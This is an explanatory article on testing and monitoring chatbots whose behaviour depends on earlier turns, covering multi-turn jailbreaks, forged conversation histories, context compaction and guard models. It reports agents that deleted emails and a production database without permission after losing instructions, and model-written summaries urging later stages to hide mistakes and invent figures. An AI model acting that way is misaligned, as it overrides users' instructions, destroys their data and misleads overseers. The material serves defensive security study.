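# Security testing and monitoring of chatbots whose behaviour depends on the conversation

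## How a chatbot's answer depends on the conversation before it

A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation with a person. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies use chatbots for customer service, tutoring, companionship and programming. Many chatbots now work as agents, meaning the model can also call tools, for instance to search a database or delete a file. Security testers check whether people can get harmful output from a chatbot and whether it does damage without anyone asking. Monitoring means looking for the same failures in live conversations.

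Much of the software that security teams already own sends one request at a time and judges each response on its own as acceptable or not. This works badly for chatbots, because a chatbot can answer a message safely on the first turn (one user message and the chatbot's reply) and harmfully on the tenth, depending on what was said in between. A history-dependent failure is a harmful or wrong reply that the same last message would have produced less often, or not at all, without the earlier turns.

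### What the model receives

When a user sends a tenth message, the model usually has no memory of the first nine turns. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the server keeps nothing between requests and the application sends the whole conversation again each time. OpenAI also describes each text-generation request as independent, but it lets an application send an identifier for the previous response and leave the storage to OpenAI's servers. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta. Even when OpenAI stores the transcript, the model still has to process it, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens as input on each new request.

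So the application, or the server on its behalf, assembles the tenth input from the system instructions, the nine earlier messages and their replies, and the new message. The operator uses the system instructions to set out how the chatbot should behave. Some products also add stored memory from other conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch; ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account.

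In symbols:

$$r_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid s, u_1, r_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Here $t$ is the number of the current turn, $u_t$ is the user's message in that turn, $r_t$ is the reply and $s$ is the system instructions. $p$ is the probability distribution that the model assigns to possible replies, and the dot stands for any possible reply. The vertical bar means "given", and the tilde means that the system draws $r_t$ from the distribution. When $t$ is 10, nineteen messages follow $s$. Nine of those are the chatbot's own earlier replies, so a bad answer on turn four becomes part of the input on turn five.

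The formula changes in long conversations. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for a single request, so an application that nears the limit has to shorten its input. A common method is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing the older turns with a summary that the model writes. The application can keep the last few turns word for word. If $m$ is the stored memory and $c$ is a summary of the first $k$ turns, the model now works from $s, m, c, u_{k+1}, r_{k+1}, \ldots, u_t$. For security purposes, the conversation history is everything from earlier turns that reaches the model in any form, which may be much less than the user can see in the chat window.

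*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, explains how earlier text affects new text through an operation called attention. Before the model scores candidates for the next token, it mixes information from all the positions in its input, giving each a weight. In the tutorial's toy example, the input is "refund order please", and the last position puts about 31% of its weight on "refund", 44% on "order" and 25% on itself. A real model repeats this over many layers and many thousands of tokens. Attention gives no built-in priority to the latest message, so a sentence from turn two can weigh heavily in the reply on turn ten.

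### Random variation is a separate matter

A chatbot may give different answers to what looks like the same question because of randomness or because the earlier conversation differed, though people tend to assume randomness. Nondeterminism is variation in replies when the model receives exactly the same full input. History dependence is variation in replies to the same last message when the earlier turns differ. A system can have either without the other.

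Most nondeterminism comes from sampling. In Hydari and Iqbal's running example, the model behind a customer-support agent assigns probabilities to four possible next steps, which are looking up the order (0.637), escalating the case (0.202), asking for clarification (0.142) and denying the request (0.019). The agent will look up the order about 64% of the time if it samples, and every time if it always takes the most likely token (temperature zero).

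A chatbot can give different replies to the same request even at temperature zero, where the replies should be identical. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different replies. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Once one token differs, the rest of the reply can differ too.

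The replies differed because the server groups many users' requests into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. When the engineers substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand replies came out identical. The new routines were slower, and in a test on a smaller model, a job that normally takes 26 seconds took 42. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still treats the effect as an unsolved practical problem, because so many tests rely on temperature zero giving reproducible replies.

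Suppose engineers turn off sampling and fix the order of addition, so that the reply is an ordinary function of the input, $r_t = f(s, u_1, r_1, \ldots, u_t)$. One user asks for a joke and gets one about a penguin, while another gets one about a lawyer. Both then write "Explain why this is funny" (this message is from OpenAI's developer guide; the jokes are invented), and the chatbot explains whichever joke it told. With no randomness left, repeating either conversation will always produce the same explanation, but the two users' explanations will differ because the earlier messages differ. A chatbot without this dependence on earlier messages would be useless for conversation, so developers can't fix the failures it causes by removing it.

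*Non-deterministic nature of prompt injection*, by the security firm NCC Group, advises sending the same test input, or slight variations of it, several times, because one clean reply proves little. This helps testers account for random variation between replies, but not for the effect of earlier messages. Even a thousand repetitions in an empty conversation don't show how the chatbot would respond after a different history. Running the test once under each of two histories is also too little to compare them. Suppose a message gets a bad reply 1% of the time on its own and 20% of the time after a certain conversation. One run of each will produce two clean replies about 79% of the time ($0.99 \times 0.80 \approx 0.79$). The tester needs many runs under each history to compare the rates.

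If a tester replays the same ten user messages, the chatbot's early replies may differ from last time, so the model may have a different input by turn ten. The tester then cannot separate the effect of the changed history from random variation in the tenth reply. To keep the history the same, the tester has to send the recorded replies along with the user messages. Anthropic's interface allows this, because the earlier replies in a request need not have come from the model.

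### Three kinds of history-dependent failure

**Deliberate escalation.** In what security researchers call a multi-turn jailbreak, a user who wants something the chatbot refuses to provide when asked directly starts with harmless general questions about the subject and moves toward the request in small steps until the chatbot answers it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, found that models that look robust when tested one prompt at a time can fail quickly over a structured conversation. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that generation, which have since been replaced, so the failure rates are no guide to current products. The finding that single-prompt tests can miss failures that emerge over a conversation is more likely to hold for newer models.

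A chatbot's answers can drift without an attacker. A companion chatbot might suggest a doctor on the first evening that someone unwell talks to it, but tell them they are definitely fine after several hundred turns of reassurance over many evenings. *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, a 2026 news report from Straight Arrow, calls the underlying weakness by its usual name, "context rot", which means that models use their input less reliably as it grows. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy organisation, told the outlet that safety mechanisms tend to work less well as a conversation lengthens. The report also mentions a study of chatbots talking to simulated or real users with symptoms of mental illness. The chatbots made unconditional promises, which counted as failure, 88% of the time, after about nine turns on average.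 These are a journalist's summaries of research, and they don't settle how much of the trouble comes from length itself, because a person in distress may also raise harder subjects later on.

An agent can do damage when an instruction goes missing from its conversation history. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent that could delete emails to go through an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until they said so. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it. A script then sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything. The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards.

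The summaries explain most of this. After compaction, 75 of the 100 sessions had lost the instruction, and 28 of those (37%) had deletions, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) that still had it. The sessions came from 20 random seeds with five continuation messages each, so they probably amount to fewer than 100 independent trials. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) nonetheless reports nearly the same figures from seven models and 1,323 episodes. Violations of a standing rule rose from 0% to 30% after compaction, and the rate was 38% where the summary had dropped the rule and 0% where it had kept it. Compaction affected rules particular to one organisation far more than general safety norms, which makes sense because an organisation's own rules may exist only in the conversation. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever compaction discards no longer reaches the model in later steps.

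How often summaries lose instructions depends heavily on who or what writes them. Wang and colleagues found average retention of 17% across their larger set of tests. In the tests where they planted the instruction themselves, keeping only the five latest turns preserved almost nothing. Retention with one commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, ranged from under 7% to 98% depending on the material and the setup. Storing the instructions separately and attaching them to the summary brought retention above 90%. When the instruction was repeated to the inbox agent after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. One published summary had changed the whole task to deleting promotional emails and spam, which repeating the instruction does not undo.

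The inbox case also shows why it can be hard to define a failure. A test oracle is the rule a test uses to decide whether an observed behaviour is a failure. For escalation, the oracle can often rely on the reply alone, because forbidden instructions are forbidden whatever came before them. But deleting ten promotional emails is acceptable unless the user has said to wait. A checker that receives only the word "continue" and the deletion cannot detect the failure, and neither can one that receives the summary, if the summary omits the instruction to wait.

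### Measuring a detector

Once someone has determined which conversations are harmful, they can score a detector by counting. For example, a hypothetical detector might examine 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful conversations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless conversations | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of truly harmful conversations that the detector flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision starts from the alarms and asks how many were justified, which here is 40 of 135, about 30%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

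$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.43,$$

and the harmonic mean stays low if either of the two is low.

A detector's precision depends on how common harmful conversations are. If the same detector checks 100,000 conversations of which only 100 are harmful, and its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged, it flags 80 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision falls below 1%. Test sets often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so a good precision or F1 score on such a set is weak evidence of how the detector will perform on a service where nearly all conversations are harmless.

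Many detectors produce a score and let the operator choose the threshold for an alarm. ROC-AUC evaluates the scores without needing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if two harmful conversations score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful conversation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives a ROC-AUC of about 0.83. ROC-AUC does not account for how rare harm is, so a detector with an excellent ROC-AUC can still overwhelm its operators with false alarms.

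### Four views on what to do

Some people think security teams should rely on ordinary tools, such as scanners and fuzzers, and on hard limits outside the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's cyber-security agency, the NCSC, recommends limits of this kind, which restrict what a system can do whatever text has reached the model. Others would check each message and each reply separately with a guard model, a second model that labels text as safe or unsafe. They argue that a harmful reply must appear in some turn and can be caught there. Advocates of conversation monitors answer that a detector has to use information from earlier turns when it judges the current one, because the evidence may be spread over many turns that each look innocent. Others would concentrate on testing before release, running whole conversations against the chatbot so that developers can find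 history-dependent failures before users do.

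## The case for ordinary security tools and limits outside the model

A security team that has to approve a new chatbot usually already has scanners and a firewall and knows how to use them. There are two reasons to keep using these tools. First, most of a chatbot is ordinary software (logins, databases, network interfaces) wrapped around a model, and ordinary tools find faults in that software. Second, the same software can limit what the chatbot can do, so that a bad reply on turn ten does little damage whatever led up to it. The second reason is more important because these limits should provide protection without anyone having to predict the conversation.

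### What each tool checks

Static analysis reads a program's source code without running it. An analyser might follow a value from a web form through the program and report a fault if the value reaches a database query without being sanitised. Its test oracle is a catalogue of forbidden patterns. Because the program isn't run, this works even if it behaves differently each time, but its logic has to be in the code. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and no analyser has a pattern for finding "gives in after eight turns" in them.

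A dynamic scanner sends requests to the running application and compares the responses. To test for SQL injection, in which text that a user types into a form runs as a command in the database, the scanner sends one input that would make a database condition true and another that would make it false. If the two responses differ, the input probably reached the database as code, because a database is deterministic. NCC Group contrasts this with prompt injection, in which text gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. Two replies from a chatbot can differ for reasons unrelated to the attack.

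Fuzzing means feeding a program a huge number of altered inputs and watching for a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The fuzzer saves the input that caused the crash, and the developer replays it to find the bug, which works only if the crash recurs. Many fuzzers also keep any input that makes the program run new lines of code and build further inputs from it. This technique is of little use inside a language model, because the model runs essentially the same code for every message, harmful or not.

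A web application firewall sits between users and the application and blocks live requests that match rules for known attacks. Those rules are its oracle. Some firewalls count requests per user, but a typical rule covers a single request and classifies a given string as dangerous or harmless regardless of what came before it. In a conversation that has escalated gradually, the decisive last message may be just a polite request to continue.

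Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, have written about applying ordinary security practices to chatbots. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by a testing manager at the security consultancy NVISO, describes a team whose chatbot had one rule, never to reveal its system instructions. The team had tested it against known attacks. Two days after launch, a user extracted the instructions with a variation missing from the tests, and nothing crashed or returned an error. NVISO still recommends conventional tests for the deterministic layer around the model, which includes input validation, output filtering, authentication and rate limits. The story is an anecdote from a firm that sells security testing, but dividing the testing this way is sensible.

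In NCC Group's demonstration, an injection fails the first time and works when the tester sends the identical text again. A tester used to testing databases would have stopped after the first failure and called the application safe. False positives are also common. A model may invent a list of its "previous instructions", and a tester who does not compare it with the real ones will report a leak that never happened. NCC Group therefore advises testers to verify each apparent success, and warns that testing takes longer when the model is less deterministic or the service permits fewer connections.

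### Tools that keep track of state

Web applications had state long before chatbots did, and researchers built security tools that account for it, though critics often claim that such tools ignore state. *Enemy of the State* (Doupé, Cavedon and colleagues, 2012) describes a scanner that explores a web application without access to its code. When the scanner repeats a request and gets a substantially different page, it infers that some request in between changed the application's state. From many such observations it builds a state machine, a map of the states and the requests that lead from one to another, and uses it to test the application in each state.

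AFLNet (Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury, 2020) applies the idea to network servers, such as file-transfer servers. It starts from recorded exchanges between a real client and a server, alters the sequence of messages, and uses the status codes in the server's replies to infer the server's state. RESTler (Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk, 2019) tests web interfaces using their formal specifications. If one request returns an identifier that another request needs, RESTler sends the two in that order. It treats an internal server error as a failure, and it found 28 bugs in GitLab, a service for hosting code.

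These tools can handle software whose behaviour depends on earlier requests because very different histories lead to the same state. Suppose an online shop has five states and accepts ten kinds of request. A tester who tries every request in every state needs only 50 tests, because it makes no difference whether a customer reached "logged in, basket full" in three steps or thirty.

Suppose users send a chatbot ten kinds of message over eight turns. There are $10^8$ possible histories, and a tester running one conversation a second would need more than three years to try them all. This count excludes differences in wording and variation in the chatbot's replies, which become part of the history.

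A chatbot is easier to test than an online shop in one respect. The shop's web server keeps its state in databases that an outside tester cannot inspect, while a chatbot's state is mostly the text that the application sends to the model, which a tester with access to the application can save and restore exactly. Many of the hundred million histories probably also have the same effect on the next reply, but nobody has a reliable rule for identifying them. A chatbot's reply includes no status code to show that the conversation has entered a state in which the model will comply with requests it refused earlier, and no specification lists such states.

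### A banking chatbot

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that can look up balances, make transfers and answer questions about accounts. Ordinary tools can find at least these faults in it:

| Fault | What the tester does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Session mix-up: two customers' transcripts share a storage key | Logs in as two test customers and alternates their requests | A made-up word from one customer's conversation appears in the other's |
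| Missing access check: the balance tool accepts any account number | Requests one customer's account with another's login | Any response except a refusal |
| Unsafe tool argument: the payment reference goes straight into a database query | Analyses the code, or fuzzes the transfer tool | A forbidden data flow, or a database error |

The session mix-up and the missing access check depend on state, but a scanner that handles logins can find both. Every fault in the table could harm the bank more than an awkward reply would, which is a good reason to run these tools first.

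A customer spends seven turns insisting that a branch manager waived the early-withdrawal fee on her savings account. On turn eight she asks whether she can withdraw the money today without a fee, and the chatbot says yes. When she asks the same question in a new conversation, the chatbot states the correct fee. The server returns a success code every time, the transcript belongs to the right customer, and her messages contain nothing that a firewall would block. A tester who knows the fee could write an automated check for this answer, but would first have to think of the seven turns that lead to it.

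### Tool descriptions as oracles

A fuzzer that only detects crashes will miss many unsafe tool arguments. If a file tool meant to stay inside one folder opens a file elsewhere, it returns the contents and reports success. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) takes its oracle, the test for whether a result is wrong, from each tool's description. Developers write these descriptions to guide when the model calls the tool and what it puts in each field. Two fields may both hold plain text, but if one description mentions a path within the workspace and the other a web address, the tool should reject different inputs in each.

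ToFu matches each field to entries in a library of 74 checks based on a public catalogue of software weaknesses. A language model helps with the matching and the first test inputs, but it does not judge the results. ToFu then generates inputs that fit the tool's format but break the rule the description implies. When it can run the tool inside its own process, it records the files, programs and network addresses the tool touches. With other tools, it can only check whether they accept an input they should have refused. This is weaker evidence, since a tool might accept a strange path and still handle it safely.

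Researchers tested 273 servers that offer tools to chatbots through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting chatbots to tools. They report verified bugs in 343 of the 3,405 tools, about one in ten, across 118 of the servers. They also found that an attacker's text could reach a tool as a valid call in all six agent frameworks they tried, so an argument is not safe merely because a model wrote it.

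ToFu does not depend on how the bad argument got into the call. The tool should reject the argument whether an attacker worked on the model for eight turns or hid an instruction in a document. But a description covers only what the tool should do in general. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the tool that deleted emails worked as it should, so ToFu would have nothing to report.

### Limiting what any reply can do

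Suppose the bank's code works out a set $A$ of actions that the chatbot may take for the logged-in customer. It uses the login and the bank's own records and never the conversation. Let $a(h)$ be the action that the system carries out after a history $h$. Then

$$\max_h \text{harm}(a(h)) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} \text{harm}(a).$$

The left side is the worst outcome over more than a hundred million possible histories, while the right side does not depend on the history. If the worst permitted action is a transfer of £200 to a payee whom the customer has already confirmed in the bank's own app, then no conversation can produce anything worse, and the bank can establish this without testing any conversations.

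The argument is sound under some conditions. The code that enforces $A$ must have no holes, and scanners and fuzzers can help find them. The bound covers only one action at a time, and fifty transfers of £200 are worse than one, so the bank also needs a daily limit on the total. Finally, all the harm must pass through actions that the code can check.

In April 2026, a coding agent working without such limits deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem with an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but gave broad permissions at the company's hosting provider. One call deleted the storage volume that held the database.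 The provider's interface did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. The account of the agent's behaviour comes from the company's founder, but a narrower token would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent's reasons were.

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested a layer of this kind on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can execute commands there. The layer intercepts each tool call before it runs. It allows operations on a safe list, compares the rest with 35 risk patterns, assesses intent with a further check, and requires a person's approval for anything high-risk. The researchers tried 47 attack scenarios with six models behind the agent. Depending on the model, 17% to 83% of attacks failed without the layer and 19% to 92% failed with it.

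The low end of that range is a poor result for the view that outside checks protect a system regardless of the model. But much of this layer is pattern matching, which can miss a command in an unusual encoding. An operating system that denies the agent access to a folder will deny it no matter how the agent writes the command. The scenarios also lasted three turns at most, so they provide little evidence about long conversations. The study supports putting checks on tool calls, but it does not show that any particular set of checks is enough.

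### Protecting the history from changes

The application has to store the conversation history somewhere. If a website lets the user's browser keep the transcript and send it back with each message, the user can edit the record of what the chatbot said earlier. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, cite a study by Kaya and colleagues of 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins did not check that the history was genuine, and forged histories made prompt injection three to eight times as successful.

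Giovanny and colleagues built a defence and a test harness for such changes. The defence uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice, any change to the text gives a different fingerprint. The application stores the transcript's fingerprint after each turn and computes it again before the next. If the two differ, it discards the altered transcript and restores the last good copy.

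In fifteen-turn test sessions, the harness rewrote the stored history at turn five to place a false claim among the chatbot's own earlier statements. The defence caught all 126 alterations with each of two models. It raised no alarm in 600 sessions with an intact history, so the true false-positive rate is probably below 0.5%. These results follow from how hash functions work, and the experiment mostly confirms that the software does what it was designed to do.

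The same harness tested four older defences against prompt injection. They flagged only 10% of the altered histories at the turn where the change happened. They also flagged between 35% and 50% of harmless sessions, because ordinary conversation contains words that the filters look for. Each percentage comes from only 20 sessions, so the exact values are uncertain, but a bank could not use defences with error rates close to these.

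Catching every alteration mattered less than one might expect, because the two models tested for this rarely adopted the false claims even without the defence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted them in 0.1% or 3.6% of turns, depending on the kind of alteration, and GLM-4.5-Air in 2.5% or 5.6%. With the defence on, GLM-4.5-Air's rates were almost unchanged, at 2.7% and 4.7%. The check helped more on a separate benchmark of poisoned memory, where it cut adoption from 77% to 37% of 35 cases. It also increased the median time per turn by about 12% to 14%, which exceeded the researchers' own limit of 5%.

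The defence caught none of 20 attacks in which the attacker could replace both the transcript and its stored fingerprint, so the fingerprints have to be kept somewhere the attacker cannot write. It also caught none of 20 attacks in which the false claim arrived in the user's current message. A further 120 sessions used either a false claim split into harmless-looking pieces or a forged chain of reasoning, and none of the checks fired. Gemini adopted the split claim in 19.5% of turns when it came in three pieces and in 34.1% when it came in ten.

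A fingerprint shows that the transcript is the one the application stored. The check still passes after a gradual escalation, because the user's messages and the chatbot's replies are all genuine.

### Memory that changes its meaning

Stored memory can become dangerous with no outsider involved. Many systems periodically merge their notes to save space, and merging can keep a claim but drop the limits on its use. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this *authority collapse*. For example, a note that a customer asked for refunds without approval might turn into a note that refunds need no approval. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. The resulting unauthorised actions stopped when the system labelled each memory with how much authority its source had. Outdated facts also cause harm. In tests where facts later reversed,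 memory systems that only added entries did worse than having no memory at all, while systems that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate.

Models can also write bad instructions into their own summaries. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises reports that OpenAI published in September 2026 about its training runs. In one run of an unreleased research model, OpenAI found 27 compaction summaries containing text that resembled a jailbreak. Most of the examples it described had no effect. But one summary, for a literature review, contained an invented rule that the answer must stay under 30 words and use no tools or citations. The model that continued from this summary followed the rule, returned a 23-word refusal and failed the task.

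OpenAI found another problem while training GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitoring flagged 2.15% of summaries for encouraging the next stage to hide mistakes or other bad behaviour, and the model often followed these instructions. One summary suggested making up historical figures that the agent could not find, and mentioning this only if the user asked. The 2.15% figure comes from training and does not describe ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A fingerprint would not catch this problem, because the application would fingerprint the bad summary like any other. Limits outside the model still work, because reading a bad summary does not give the model any extra permissions.

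### Rules lost in compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but take no action until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails without asking. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

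The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* adds that she repeatedly told the agent to stop. The entry describes attempted deletions, while Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher at an industry congress who said that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The diagnosis is Yue's own, and she had doubts about part of it. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find beforehand but thought she might have missed one. Still, experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Chen produced the same failure under controlled conditions, which makes her explanation plausible. Her orders to stop also went through the conversation, whereas cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox would have worked however it interpreted her messages.

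Compaction loses more rules over a long task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that, of three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between programmers and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. This is bad for safety because nobody notices a missing prohibition until the agent does the prohibited thing, whereas omitting part of the specification tends to produce visibly wrong software.

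In Chen's experiments, how well the agent followed a rule after compaction depended heavily on where the application kept the rule. A rule in the system instructions, which compaction left untouched, was followed as well after compaction as before. When the same rule came from a user's instruction, violations rose by 50 percentage points. The increase was 45 points for a stored memory and 33 for the output of a tool. As Chen cut the summary's word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. An attacker can exploit this by putting text in a document that the agent reads, since that text can influence what the summary leaves out.

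An application can avoid some of these losses by shortening the history without rewriting it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that replacing old tool results with placeholders cost less than summarising and let agents solve as many programming tasks. The application can also pin the rules, attaching them unchanged after every compaction. In Chen's main tests, pinning took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. It was less effective for Wang and colleagues' inbox agent, which sometimes deleted emails even when the instruction was back in its context. Agents can also stop following rules when nothing has been summarised, and OpenAI says that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs.

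A check outside the model would do better than pinning for many of these rules. Chen's scenarios included a ban on emails to outside addresses, a spending limit of $100 and a restriction to one data-centre region. Chen counted violations with a program that inspects the agent's tool call, for instance checking whether the recipient's address belongs to the company. An operator could run much the same program before the call goes out instead of afterwards, and block any violation. No outside emails would then be sent, regardless of what the summary had kept or how the agent had read it.

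Some rules are harder to code. A user who writes "leave anything from my sister alone" in the middle of a conversation expects the agent to comply, but no administrator has programmed that rule. The application can ask for approval before every deletion, which would have protected Yue's inbox. But this removes much of the benefit of having an agent, and a person who approves two hundred deletions in a row may stop reading the requests.

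### When the text is the harm

Shan and colleagues left harmful text out of their study because they were concerned with what an agent does on a computer. That is a reasonable choice for a coding agent, but a companion chatbot can do harm without making a tool call, for example by telling a sick person they are definitely fine. Its set $A$ contains only one action, sending text to the user, so the right side of the inequality is as bad as the worst text the model can write. The bound still holds, but it is useless here, as it is for a multi-turn jailbreak that ends in dangerous instructions.

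An operator can cap the number of turns to prevent long histories, but the cap has to be low. In the mental-health study that Straight Arrow described, a cap of twenty turns would usually have come too late. An operator can also have ordinary code, rather than the model, supply certain answers. The bank's code could insert the withdrawal fee from the customer's records every time the subject comes up, and then seven turns of insistence would not change the fee given. This works when the right answer is in a database. No database holds the right reply to someone who is unwell, so a person or another program has to judge the model's reply.

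## The case for checking each message and reply separately

The program that judges a chatbot's text is usually a guard model, which an operator can run on every user message before the chatbot answers and on every reply before the user reads it. Supporters of this approach accept that earlier turns influence the reply, but they expect any resulting harm to show in the reply itself.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

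*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard from Meta. Each request has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required answer format. The guard then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. Because the guard is a language model, it assigns a probability to "unsafe" before it writes anything, and an operator can use that probability as the guard's score.

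The guard checks user messages and chatbot replies separately because users and chatbots handle the same subject differently. In the paper's example, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot gives an unsafe reply that suggests stealing one from a zoo.

The researchers built their training and test data from 13,997 pairs of a message and a reply. They kept only the opening message of each source conversation, so the guard was not trained on requests that build up over several turns, although its format accepts long conversations. A later template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* also includes the conversation but has the guard judge only the last message. "Checking each message separately" can therefore mean judging one message with or without the rest of the conversation as context.

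Some guards, such as Qwen3Guard, have a third label, "controversial". Operators can treat texts with this label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested both modes on 256-word inputs. In strict mode, one version of Qwen3Guard caught 88% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless ones. In loose mode, it caught 57% and wrongly flagged 4%. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes another version that gives a new label after every token, so an operator can cut off a reply partway through.

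### From labels to a verdict on the conversation

A guard that judges one text at a time produces a list of labels, and the operator still needs a rule for the whole conversation. The any-turn rule flags a conversation as soon as the guard flags one of its turns. If $s_t$ is the guard's score for turn $t$ and $\tau$ is the threshold, the rule raises an alarm when

$$\max_t s_t \ge \tau.$$

*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that directs requests to different models and scores each user message separately. Each request already contains the whole conversation, so the software can rescore every user message and take the highest score without keeping any records. Its designers assume that even a gradual escalation must include at least one message that looks like an attack.

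The rule gives the guard many chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent. A harmless conversation of 20 turns escapes an alarm only if every turn does, so the chance of a false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18.$$

If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations would set off the alarm. If it judges the message and the reply separately, with the same error rate on each, there are 40 chances for a false alarm and the figure rises to 33%. To keep false alarms to 1% of 20-turn conversations, an operator needs a guard that is wrong on only about 0.05% of turns.

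In practice, false alarms will cluster. A nurse who asks about overdoses for 20 turns may set off several, while someone planning a holiday sets off none. Clustering brings the share of flagged conversations below 18%. The share would be 1% if a guard flagged either every turn of a conversation or none. But clustering also means that the same few users, such as the nurse, get nearly all the false alarms.

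Many guards also have error rates above 1% on difficult text. On the 256-word inputs, the 15 guard settings that Chen and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 4% and 33% of harmless texts. Some of these texts came from collections designed to resemble dangerous requests, so the rates should be lower in ordinary conversation. But if a guard wrongly flagged 4% of turns, with independent errors, it would still raise at least one false alarm in 56% of harmless 20-turn conversations.

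Checking every turn also gives the guard more chances to catch a harmful conversation. If three turns are recognisably harmful and the guard has an independent 60% chance of catching each, the any-turn rule catches the conversation 94% of the time. If no turn is recognisably harmful, the rule flags the conversation about as often as a harmless one of the same length.

### What a guard gains by ignoring the history

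When a multi-turn jailbreak produces dangerous instructions, a guard that reads only the user's last message may find nothing harmful in it. But a guard that reads the reply can detect the instructions, just as it could if the user had asked for them directly in a single message.

Critics of separate checks tend to focus on the user's intent. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers can evade turn-level moderation by spreading unsafe intent across a dialogue, and *SpecGuard* (2026) argues that in such attacks no single message contains the intent. Both may be right, but a guard that checks each reply could still stop the attack, because it doesn't need to know what the user intended.

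Separate checks also take less computation. If each of 20 turns contains 300 tokens, a guard that reads every turn once processes 6,000 tokens. A guard that rereads the whole conversation after each turn processes 63,000, though it can save some of this work by storing intermediate results. Separate checks are also easier to audit, because an alarm points to one text, which a reviewer can read and run through the guard again without reconstructing the conversation. If the guard checks each message as it arrives, later compaction can't remove anything it needed.

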